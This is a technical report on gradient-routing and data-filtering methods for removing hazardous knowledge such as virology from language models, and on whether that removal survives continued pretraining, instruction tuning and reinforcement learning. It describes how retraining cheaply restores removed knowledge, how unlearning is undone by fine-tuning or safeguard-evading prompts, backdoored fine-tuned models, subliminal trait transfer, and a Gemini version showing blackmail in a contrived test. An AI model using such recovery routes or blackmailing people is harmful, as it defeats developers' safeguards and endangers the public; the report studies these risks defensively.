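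Adapters can also be combined without simply adding them together. *MoLoRA* (2026) loads several adapters and uses a learned router to choose between them for each token, so a request to solve an equation in Python can draw on both a mathematics adapter and a programming one. For access control, the router would choose only from the adapters that a customer is allowed to use. This might avoid most of the loss that Roland and colleagues found, although tokens that depend on two subjects at once would be harder to handle.

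A developer could also train one adapter on virology and cybersecurity together for the customers who need both. At the rates used in the experiment, this would take about 1% as many tokens as the pretraining run. Covering all 11 combinations of two or more subjects would take roughly 15% to 20% as many, so GRAM's composability saves a lot only if customers want many different combinations.

### Why adapters might fall behind

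Roland and colleagues think the small amount of restricted text and the single pass through it favoured adapters. They cite earlier research suggesting that adapters may lack the capacity to learn as much as a model can in pretraining.

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each adapter had more weights than tokens of restricted text to learn from, so it isn't surprising that the adapters had enough capacity. With far more text, an adapter or a GRAM module of the same size could run out of capacity. GRAM's core could still learn from the restricted text, but the model underneath an adapter couldn't, because it is frozen. A developer could make the adapter larger, which would use more memory but wouldn't affect the pretraining run.

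When the model learns virology could also matter. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less effectively from fine-tuning than from pretraining. Virology learned from the start can influence how the rest of the model develops, while an adapter has to build on what the filtered model already represents. Any resulting gap would probably show up more in hard problems that combine virology with other subjects than in the average loss on virology papers.

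The experiment on children's stories gives some indication of what happens when a larger share of the text is restricted. The four restricted topics made up about a twelfth of the stories, assuming all 48 topics were equally common, compared with 1% of the text in the larger experiment. Roland and colleagues found that the adapters scored 0.84 on the general stories and the fully fine-tuned copies scored 0.87, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. The most likely reason is the fixed compute budget. The adapters trained on two batches of general stories for every batch of restricted ones, so adapter training used about a quarter of the budget and left the shared model with a shorter run.

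Training the adapters on more general text raised the general score from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered the score on retained topics from 1.06 to 0.90. Adapters were still better than GRAM at removal, with a lower score on removed topics (0.69 against 0.77). The results on stories suggest that the drawbacks of adapters grow with the restricted share, but not that adapters stop working.

Roland and colleagues say they didn't test meaningfully different settings, so they can't tell whether the methods are similar in general or only in this case. They couldn't have learned this from their scaling study either, because it kept the share of restricted text and the number of passes fixed.

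## Whether the separation survives continued pretraining and retraining

A routed model finishes pretraining with its knowledge of each restricted subject mostly confined to weights that the developer can delete. Most developers then continue pretraining on different data. During this stage, the core, meaning the weights the developer keeps, can learn a restricted subject from new text that the developer failed to label. The core and the removable weights can also come to depend on each other, so that deleting the removable weights damages other abilities. After the deletion, anyone who has the remaining weights can retrain the model on the subject.

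There is direct evidence about retraining, and some about co-adaptation within a single pretraining run, but none about a second stage of pretraining. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues report continuing to pretrain a routed model and then ablating it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which tested a related design, doesn't report this either. The effect of a second stage therefore has to be inferred from shorter experiments and from how each design works.

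### Co-adaptation under plain masking

Ghosal and colleagues, who later designed NULLs, wanted to stop models from memorizing text repeated many times in their training data. They built a small test case from children's stories, with 100 stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 others that appeared once.

The researchers searched an ordinary model for the hidden units that held the repeated stories. When the repeated text included random strings of tokens, one of their two search methods found units that they could delete with little harm to the model. Natural stories were much harder to remove without damaging the model, apparently because it stored them with the same features that it used for English in general. They also proved, for a simplified network, that ordinary training is biased towards this kind of overlap. Whatever a model learns in a later stage of ordinary training would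 presumably overlap just as much with the rest of what it has learned.

Next they tried a form of masking close to Cloud and colleagues' 2024 method. They set aside some hidden units in every MLP as the removable part and treated the rest as the core. The repeated stories updated only the removable units, and the other stories updated only the core. The model was clearly worse than an ordinary one even before ablation. The repeated stories made up about two-fifths of the training examples, and the core's hidden units had learned nothing from them. Ablation then raised the loss on new stories, and the increase was larger the longer the model had trained.

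Masking had kept the two sets of updates separate, but the core still came to depend on the removable part because the removable part's output in the forward pass changes the prediction, and therefore the error the core learns from. Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network. Even when masking confines a memorized example to one unit, deleting that unit doesn't produce the network that would have resulted from never training on the example. In their analysis, the difference grows with further training, so it may be a problem for a model that is about to train on another trillion tokens.

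The two-weight model used earlier to explain absorption can also explain co-adaptation. The prediction is $c + r$, with $c$ in the core and $r$ in the removable part, and the target is 1. Here the weights represent an ability the developer wants to keep, such as basic English, which virology papers also teach. Suppose that routed text has raised $r$ to 0.875, and that training on general text then keeps the removable part on and updates only $c$. The prediction reaches the target when $c$ is 0.125, so $c$ stops there, and after ablation the core has only an eighth of the English required.

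Co-adaptation is the same process as absorption, except that it affects knowledge the developer wants to keep. In both cases, the core fails to learn something because the removable part already predicts it.

### Training the core to work alone

One remedy is to train on some general text with the removable part off. In the two-weight model, the core's error on this text is $1 - c$, so training raises the core's weight $c$ towards 1. When routed text is next trained on with both parts on, the prediction is too high, so the removable part's weight $r$ falls. The removable part gradually loses what it learned about English, except for what the core lacks. Training on any share of general text this way is eventually enough, but a smaller share takes longer.

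SGTM and GRAM both include this step, and neither needed the repair that the 2024 method required after ablation. Both also let some text update the core and the removable part together, which relaxes the strict division that Ghosal and colleagues tested.

The best evidence that this step prevents co-adaptation comes from Roland and colleagues' sweep of core robustness on the children's stories. When a module had been on for every batch of general text, the ablated model did much worse on general stories. Leaving the modules off for a fifth of those batches was enough to prevent this. That fits the two-weight model, in which even a small share of training without the removable part makes a large difference. Co-adaptation therefore looks like a mostly solved problem within one pretraining run. It may still cause some of SGTM's loss of compute efficiency, but the experiments don't separate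 it from other causes.

Memorization Sinks prevents co-adaptation differently, by keeping each sink neuron off for most stories so that the always-on units can't rely on it. As in NULLs, each story's identifier selects some units from a pool of sink neurons. In the main experiment, 70% of each MLP's hidden units were always on and learned from every story, including the repeated ones. The other 30% formed the pool, and each story switched on 30% of that pool.

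With all the sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model did, but it still partly remembered the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. Deleting the sinks from that model closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

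Late in the smaller run, the shared units began to lose what they had learned of the repeated stories, probably because of interference from other stories, as in NULLs. Longer training therefore improved the separation in this design, whereas it made plain masking worse. The separation depended on consistent identifiers. The method still worked when one in ten appearances of a repeated story had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the stories much less well when one in two did. A second stage of mostly text without identifiers could easily weaken the separation even more.

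Shilov and colleagues say that their weakest form of SGTM, which masks only the first matrix of each MLP, closely resembles Memorization Sinks. This variant had a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology than either data filter. But it used one fixed set of removable units for all biology text, so it didn't test the rotating selection that is supposed to make Memorization Sinks work.

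Knowledge that the model first learns in a second stage is the most exposed to co-adaptation. If the core already predicts something fully, then $c = 1$ and $r = 0$, and more training on it changes neither weight. For something new to both parts, both weights start at 0. If the developer trains the whole model with the removable part on, each weight rises to 0.5, and ablation later deletes half of the new knowledge. After a stage devoted to software engineering, for example, ablation could leave the model's English intact but not its new coding skills. Real networks don't store each skill in its own pair of weights, so older skills could suffer too.

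### Retraining a model after ablation

A relearning test measures whether ablation removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. Unlearning tends to do the latter. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on the subject, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, using prompts designed to get around safeguards, or rephrasing the question. Rephrasing a question can't teach a model anything, so the knowledge must still have been there. The result with unrelated tasks is the most worrying for continued pretraining, because a developer could bring the knowledge back by accident.

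Two studies of data filtering have retrained models on more data than any relearning test of a routed model has used. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter language models. Their classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences.

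| Study and model | Removal method | Tokens on the subject | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | SGTM | 92 million | Matched the ordinary model |
| | Strict filter | 92 million | Matched the ordinary model |
| | Weak filter | 85 million | Matched the ordinary model |
| | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | Matched the ordinary model |
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million | GRAM | 0.5 million per subject | Compute ratio of 0.61 |
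| | Data filtering | 0.5 million per subject | Compute ratio of 0.58 |
| | Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.5 million per subject | Compute ratio of 0.91 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Data filtering | About 300 million | Resisted training up to this amount |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion (proteins) | Data filtering | Up to 1.4 billion | Matched the ordinary model |

The token counts aren't directly comparable, because Shilov and colleagues measured how long each model had to train to predict biology as well as the ordinary model did, while Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of text and measured how much of the knowledge came back. The scores aren't directly comparable either, since those for GRAM and filtering are for models with virology on, while the unlearning score is an average over five capability profiles.

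In the SGTM test, all the weights could change, and half of the text was biology. Relearning took 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the 137 million in the original training data. The ablated model therefore needed roughly as much biology training as a model learning the subject for the first time, which is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone. RMU, the unlearning method, had changed the MLP weights in only three of the model's 16 layers. Most of the weights that held biology were presumably still intact, which would explain why RMU took only a seventh as much text to undo.

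The difference between 85 and 92 million tokens means little. It is 25 training steps, and all four results are multiples of 25 steps, so it may just be the interval between measurements.

SGTM's general knowledge was slightly weaker than that of the filtered models, which could have made it slower to relearn. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long as the weakly filtered model to return to the ordinary model's level, and it had relearned less than the strictly filtered model only for about the first 100 steps. So SGTM seems about as durable as filtering, but there is no good reason to think it is more durable.

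GRAM has been tested with much less retraining text, half a million tokens per subject, which is about 1.3% of the text on that subject in the 800-million-parameter model's training data. Roland and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes over this text and kept the best result, so the training wasn't necessarily short. They describe the test as modelling a limited adversary, and they expect that someone with much more text or compute could partly restore the missing knowledge even in a model trained on filtered data. SGTM's separation broke down only after about 180 times as many tokens, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for GRAM.

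### How long filtering holds

Models trained with either routing method relearned at about the same rate as filtered models, so the two filtering studies roughly indicate the best a developer could expect from routing.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues view the same result less favorably. They treat 305 million tokens as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance and estimate that this would cost less than 100 USD in computing time. The two descriptions are compatible, since a filtered model can improve slowly for 10,000 steps and still end up close to an unfiltered one, but they suggest very different conclusions about how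 much protection the filter gives.

Maiwald and colleagues then measured recovery in protein models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins and left their performance on others almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, as it did for GRAM.

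Retraining on the missing proteins undid nearly all of this. The most expensive case was the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids. Restoring it took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), at an estimated cost of 47 to 79 USD. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the model had taken about

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations,}$$

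or 5,700 exaFLOPs, so recovery took at most 0.4% as much. Performance on other proteins got slightly worse in the process. In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that retraining had closed on viral ones.

This is also small compared with the viral data that the ordinary models were trained on. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the protein entries. If those proteins were of average length, an ordinary model trained on about 15 billion viral tokens, and the filtered model caught up with less than a tenth of that. The SGTM model needed an amount equal to two-thirds of the biology in its training data to catch up.

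One likely reason is the length of the original training. The 3-billion-parameter protein model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and the smaller ones on more, while the SGTM model trained on about 20. Late in a long run, the model learns less from each additional token on a subject, so a short period of retraining can make up most of what the model missed because of filtering. Frontier developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, so their models could respond to retraining more like the protein models did. Nobody has tested this explanation, and proteins also differ from text in many ways.

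Recovery took more computation as the protein models grew, rising from less than 0.04 exaFLOPs at 35 million parameters to between 4.1 and 4.6 at 650 million. This is partly because larger models use more computation per token, but the number of tokens also rose, from around 400 million at 150 million parameters to about 1.1 billion at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. The larger models improved faster at each step, but they started further behind. Rathi and Radford had found a different pattern in language models, so it isn't clear that recovery would also become harder as language models grow.

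AISI's summary of its paper *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The paper makes the stronger claim that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Both conclusions rest on one training run per model and on a single architecture, which is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with. The cost estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. The tests measure how well a model predicts proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm.

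The study doesn't include a routed model. But if routing only approximates filtering, publishing an ablated model's weights would probably delay the return of the knowledge without preventing it. This protection would be much weaker than permanent removal, but still stronger than that of RMU, which took 13 million tokens to undo.

### Restricted text in a second stage

A developer who keeps the weights private doesn't have to worry about strangers retraining the model, but could retrain it by accident. Suppose that continued pretraining uses 1 trillion tokens, and that 0.01% of them are about the restricted subject and nobody has detected them. That makes

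$$10^{12} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{8} \text{ tokens,}$$

or 100 million, slightly more than the 92 million that restored the small SGTM model.

An undetected rate of 0.01% is plausible. If virology made up 0.25% of the text, as it did in the GRAM experiments, and a classifier caught 98% of it, the classifier would miss 0.005% of the text, or 50 million tokens per trillion. At a rate of 0.01%, the K2-Horizon flagship's 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training would contain 190 million undetected tokens.

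The comparison with SGTM is rough, however, because half of the text in the SGTM test was biology, while here the restricted text would be one token in 10,000. A model can forget a lot between two such texts. Ghosal and colleagues trained an ordinary model on one story every 40 steps and found that it repeatedly learned the story and then partly forgot it. Such forgetting would protect the core mainly against details that appear in only one or two papers. Training would keep reinforcing facts that appear in hundreds of papers, and those facts are probably more useful.

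The SGTM figure also applies to a model with 254 million parameters and to encyclopedia articles. A frontier model would probably need far more text to match an ordinary model of its size, but it might reach a dangerous level of knowledge well before then. The undetected text would be atypical too, because classifiers tend to miss text that looks least like the subject, and much of it may teach the model very little.

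Whether the removable part is still in place probably matters more than any of this. Shilov and colleagues deleted it before the relearning test, so the core had to reduce the whole error itself. If a developer leaves it switched on during the second stage, it can already predict much of the undetected text, so the core has less to learn. In the bilingual stories, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% for the largest model. At those rates, 100 million undetected tokens would teach the core about as much as 0.5 to 2 million tokens would teach an ordinary model. With the removable part deleted or switched off, the core would learn from all 100 million.

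The two-weight model gives some reason to expect even less leakage in a second stage of training than in pretraining, because unlabelled text does the most damage before the removable part has learned anything, and by the second stage that part is already trained. But the pretraining leakage rates come from 64-million-parameter models learning Spanish, and nobody has measured leakage in a second stage.

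During continued pretraining, the removable part has to be on for undetected restricted text, so that it can absorb the restricted subject, but off for at least some of the new general text, so that the core learns to work without it. SGTM's three kinds of data already allow for both. Uncertain text would run with the removable part on, and text that the developer is confident is safe would run with it off. The developer would therefore treat continued pretraining as another round of routed pretraining, with labels and masks, and ablate the removable part only when that round is finished.

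The optimizer needs the same care, because AdamW can shrink a module's weights even when they receive no gradient. With the weight decay of 0.1 that Roland and colleagues used at 800 million parameters and the peak learning rate of their largest run, 20,000 steps without a gradient would roughly halve an unused module's weights. The knowledge meant for a vetted laboratory would fade while the core learned something else. GRAM avoids this by keeping a separate optimizer for each module, but the developer would have to do the same in the second stage.

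Perfect labels wouldn't prevent every increase in the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, using only non-viral proteins. The rank correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and real measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the ordinary model's score before any fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

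The ordinary model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter was still working relative to an ordinary model. But the filtered model had become considerably better at the subject it was supposed to lack, without seeing any new data on it. A language model could improve at virology in the same way during a stage that contained only permitted biology and chemistry. A developer would therefore need to retest the ablated model's absolute ability after every stage, including stages with no restricted text.

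## Whether the separation survives instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model that continues text to answer questions and follow requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly), would reinforce or erode the separation in a model trained with GRAM. They say the same uncertainty applies to adapters. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test. The nearest evidence comes from models that had no routing in pretraining.

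Tuning also makes the separation harder to measure. Suppose an ablated model answers virology questions better after tuning. It may have learned virology from the tuning examples, or it may only have learned how to answer questions, which lets it use virology that was already in its core. A developer could check by giving an ablated model and a filtered model the same tuning, with no virology in the examples. If both improved equally, tuning would have made background knowledge easier to use. If the ablated model improved more, its core probably kept some virology from pretraining that didn't show up in its loss. The developer could then add virology examples to see how much the core learns from them.

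### Four orders of ablation and tuning

A developer can delete the modules before or after tuning, and can choose which weights to update during tuning. The table shows the number of tuning runs for the five profiles from the earlier cost comparison.

| Order of work | Modules during tuning | Weights that change | Tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate, then tune each profile | Only those in the profile | Core and any module in the profile | 5 |
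| Tune everything, then ablate | All on | All | 1 |
| Keep routing during tuning | Depends on the example's label | Depends on the example's label | 1 |
| Freeze the modules and tune the core | All off, or on but frozen | Core only | 1 |

If the developer ablates the modules before tuning, the public version never runs a module during tuning, so it can't come to depend on one. But, as in continued pretraining, the core gets the full update from any virology the classifier missed. If 0.01% of the K2-Horizon flagship's 330 billion tuning tokens were undetected virology, that would be 33 million tokens, more than a third of the amount that restored biology in the small SGTM model. The effect would probably be smaller than this comparison suggests, because developers usually compute the loss only on the answers, so the model would learn less from a virology paper pasted into a question than from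 one it had to predict.

Tuning five profiles separately at that length would take about 11% as many tokens as the flagship's pretraining, and tuning all 16 would take about 35%. Separate tuning would also produce a different core for each profile, which would lose much of GRAM's advantage over filtering. A developer could avoid this by putting each profile's tuning into a small adapter and keeping the core shared. To measure the leakage, a developer could add known numbers of virology questions and answers to the tuning data and compare how quickly the virology scores of the ablated model and a filtered model rise.

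Tuning with every module on takes one run, and the modules can absorb much of the undetected virology. The risk is co-adaptation. Following instructions is a new skill for every part of the model, so the core and the modules may each learn only part of it. In the earlier toy model, a core weight trained alongside four module weights would learn only 0.2 of the new skill. The loss should be much smaller in a real model such as the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, whose core has all of the attention heads and about 71% of the MLP hidden units. The public version could still follow instructions less well than the version for a virology laboratory, which keeps one more module.

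Tuning could also lead the model to make up answers. The core would learn to answer virology questions fluently while the module supplied the facts, and after ablation it might go on answering fluently without them. A developer could test for both problems by switching the modules off one at a time after tuning, then scoring the model on general instructions and on how often it answers "I don't know." Running some of the general tuning examples with the modules off would probably prevent most of the dependence, as it did in pretraining.

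Keeping the routing on means applying all of GRAM's pretraining rules to the tuning examples. One run then serves all the profiles and can teach them different behaviour. For example, the core can learn to decline a virology question when the module is off, and the module can learn to answer it. But the laboratory's version also includes the core, so the module would have to overcome the core's tendency to decline, and that version might refuse more than it should.

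Routing is difficult during instruction tuning because a single label can fit an example badly. One example may include a long chain of reasoning that starts in chemistry, passes through virology and ends in statistics. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* shows that routing can work during supervised fine-tuning, but its base model was frozen and had not been pretrained with routing. For a routed model, the obvious experiment is to hide a known share of the labels, then tune two copies on the same examples, one with the masks and one without. Comparing the two copies after ablation would show what the masks contribute.

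The last option is to freeze the modules. If they are off while the core trains, the core can't depend on them, but it learns fully from undetected virology, as it would if the developer had ablated them first. If they are on, they already predict part of each virology example, which leaves the core less to learn. But only the core can correct the remaining error, and it may adapt to their presence. In both cases the modules keep their knowledge because their weights don't change, but they may no longer work once the core has changed. The developer could test this by comparing virology performance with the module on, before and after tuning. If performance had dropped, the developer could retrain the module on the original virology papers with the core frozen, which would take little compute.

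With adapters, a developer can finish all the post-training of a filtered model and only then train the adapters, so that they fit the final core from the start. Training an adapter on virology papers might make the model worse at following instructions when the adapter is on, but it can't affect the public version. GRAM doesn't allow this order because its modules have to train alongside the core during pretraining, so they must still work after post-training changes the core.

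### How far tuning moves existing knowledge

A frozen module will get slightly different inputs after tuning, because supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights in the layers before it. For a simple MLP module with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and nonlinear function $\sigma$, a small shift $\delta$ in the input $h$ changes the output by approximately

$$W_2\,\big(\sigma'(W_1 h)\odot W_1\delta\big).$$

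The shift does no harm if $W_1\delta$ is close to zero, meaning that the module's hidden units don't respond to it. Its effect therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. Later layers must also continue to process the module's output in the same way.

The most encouraging evidence that both conditions could hold comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single MLP neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other named thing. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" through a model and recorded each neuron's activation $z$, standardized against its activation on unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

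$$S = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(z)^2}{\operatorname{sd}(z)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt that names the same entity.

For each of 200 popular entities, Yona and colleagues took the top neuron in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They reversed and amplified the neuron's activation to test whether the model needed it. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score on facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

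They then repeated the search on the instruction-tuned version. The top neuron, out of more than half a million in the model, was the same as before for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the test. Ordinary instruction tuning had evidently left these neurons in place and still in use, even though it could change any weight.

This is good news for a developer who wants to tune the core and keep the modules, but it provides little evidence about leakage. The old neuron for a fact can keep working while tuning creates a second route to the same fact, which in a routed model might run through the core. The test also reversed neurons, which is harsher than ablation, where they are set to zero. Deleting a neuron that passed the test therefore might not remove the facts.

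In the base model, 99% of the neurons were in the first six of 28 layers, where changes to earlier layers have had little chance to build up. GRAM has modules in every layer, so the later ones may receive larger shifts. The results were also much weaker in OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, where only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the test. Yona and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version only for Qwen2.5.

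Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yona and colleagues likewise describe the neurons they studied as access points to facts spread across the network. Instruction tuning could leave an access point intact while moving other parts of the route to a fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The fine-tuned models had deliberate flaws, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining.

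If broad instruction tuning works the same way, it should matter a great deal whether the modules are on. With the virology module on, learning to answer virology questions would mostly mean making new use of neurons in the module, which would reinforce the separation. With the module deleted, the nearest useful neurons would be those in the core that deal with cells, proteins and medicine, and tuning might build some virology out of them. This extrapolates from small, targeted changes to a much broader stage of training, but it makes a testable prediction that undetected virology examples should raise the ablated model's virology score less if the module was on during tuning than if it was deleted.

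### The warning about old maps

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a reason for more caution. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, they studied the common approach of locating the parts of a model that perform a task and updating only those parts. To see whether the parts stay in the same place, they repeatedly extracted the circuit for each task from Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during supervised fine-tuning. A task's circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task.

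They measured movement by adding up how much each connection's causal effect had changed:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}}\right|.$$

Here $I_{ij}$ is how much the output changes when the researchers interfere with the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. The circuits changed substantially, even for a gender task on which the model was already over 85% accurate before tuning. Connections in attention changed much more than those in the MLPs.

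Chen and colleagues then tested whether the original map was useful for choosing which components to tune. For each task, they updated only the 800 components identified by the map and compared this with updating only 800 random components. On arithmetic, both did better than updating the whole model, but the mapped components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. A map taken from a model that had already finished tuning worked much better, which suggests that the original map was out of date.

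Maps were somewhat more useful for knowledge. When Chen and colleagues tried to make a model unlearn hazardous biology, it got 73.6% of the questions wrong with the map, 71.6% with random components and 68.5% when every weight could change. They think the map works on such tasks because knowledge is mainly in the MLPs, which move less. But a lead of two percentage points over random components is weak support for relying on a fixed location.

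GRAM has an advantage over these circuit maps because it creates its boundary by controlling what each part of the model learns, while researchers draw the maps after training and may miss parts that matter. Most of the movement that Chen and colleagues saw would be harmless in a routed model, as long as it stayed within the core. But their result shows that where a model handled a task before tuning is a poor guide to where tuning will put new knowledge. A developer who stops routing after pretraining can't assume that new virology knowledge will go into the virology module just because the old knowledge is there.

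GRAM's separation may also survive instruction tuning better than SGTM's, because SGTM's removable part includes attention heads. If attention changes more than MLPs during tuning, that part may be harder to keep separate. No experiment has compared the two methods.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to use a model's weights before tuning to predict where its mechanisms will be afterward. Choosing whole components worked better than choosing individual neurons, but the time needed to find the components rose steeply with model size. The paper also notes that this research typically uses tasks with tightly controlled answers, often a single token. Ordinary instruction tuning uses much longer answers, so Chen and colleagues' circuits may not move the same way there.

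Gradient size doesn't seem to predict this reliably either. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tested whether blocks with small gradients stay similar to the base model, and found the opposite in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It used the gradient norm divided by the weight norm, the same ratio that Shilov and colleagues used to study absorption. A favourable ratio at the end of pretraining is therefore weak evidence about where tuning will change a routed model. However, the Gemma gradients came from general text because the real tuning data isn't public.

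### When another model writes the tuning data

Developers often have an existing model (the teacher) write the answers in the tuning data for a new one (the student). This practice could matter a lot for safety, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of the safety-relevant properties it studied in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this claim to other model families.

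Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering a teacher's answers is often surprisingly ineffective at keeping its bad habits out of a student. They studied three traits in a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. By swapping parts of the tuning process between Gemini and Olmo, an open model, they traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, while negative emotion depended less on it.

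For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. One plausible explanation is that the new answers taught the student a different habit, whereas dropping the prompts left the old teacher's influence in the rest of the data. Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons why filtering failed, and don't know which features of the data carry the traits.

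One of their candidates is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In research published by Anthropic, a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

A developer using GRAM could easily meet that condition, because the natural teacher for the public version is the full version with every module on, and the two have exactly the same core. The experiments on teachers concern traits, such as a preference for owls, so it is only a hypothesis that factual knowledge such as virology could also pass between the two through harmless answers. A preference for owls is one simple tendency, whereas unrelated answers would have to convey many specific details to teach a laboratory method.

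The design of GRAM also gives some reason to doubt it. The teacher differs from the ablated student only in having the modules, so the student would have to rebuild the modules' function in its core. On text unrelated to virology, the virology module should have little effect on the teacher's answers, so the student would have little to copy. The effect isn't zero, because the modules also train on general text.

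A more ordinary kind of leakage seems more likely. A teacher model with virology knowledge will use it whenever it helps, such as when answering a harmless question about why a vaccine must stay cold. A filter that checks only the questions would let such answers through. The developer should label the answers too, or have the ablated model write the tuning data for its own profile. The ablated model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have, but the developer loses the benefit of a stronger teacher.

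An experiment could distinguish these two kinds of leakage. The full model and its ablated version would answer the same questions, none of them about virology, and the developer would remove every answer that mentioned the subject. The developer would then train one copy of the ablated model on each set of answers. If the copy trained on the full model's answers became better at virology, the developer could repeat the test with a student that has a different base model. Subliminal transfer should then disappear, but the student would still learn any facts that had slipped past the filter.

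## Routing updates during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training, and it could undo a separation made in pretraining. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether it does. Researchers have paid more attention to applying routing during reinforcement learning itself, to confine bad habits that the model picks up from its own attempts.

### Whether a pretrained separation stays in place

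Roland and colleagues evaluated their GRAM models after pretraining, so their results don't cover reinforcement learning. Research on ordinary models gives some grounds for optimism. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Some structure from pretraining also survives it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions by examining the last weight matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. It finds that groups of problematic vocabulary from pretraining persist through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

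The paper explains this with the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a small change to a matrix can rotate its main directions. For a symmetric matrix and a change $E$, the angle of rotation $\theta$ satisfies, roughly,

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the gap in strength between that direction and the others. A small $E$ can't rotate a strong, well-separated direction very far. Knowledge of one subject may well lie in weaker directions with small gaps, however, and there the theorem promises much less.

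Two other papers provide similar evidence. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly added highly specialized internal features, while reinforcement learning changed features more gradually and largely preserved the base model's representations. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts favours solutions whose output probabilities stay close to the base model's.

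But a model can keep the same outputs while its knowledge moves between the removable part and the rest of the network. In the earlier two-weight model, the prediction $c + r$ equals 1 if $c = 0$ and $r = 1$, and also if $c = r = 0.5$. Comparing outputs with the removable part switched on can't distinguish these cases, although ablating $r$ removes the whole prediction in the first case and only half of it in the second.

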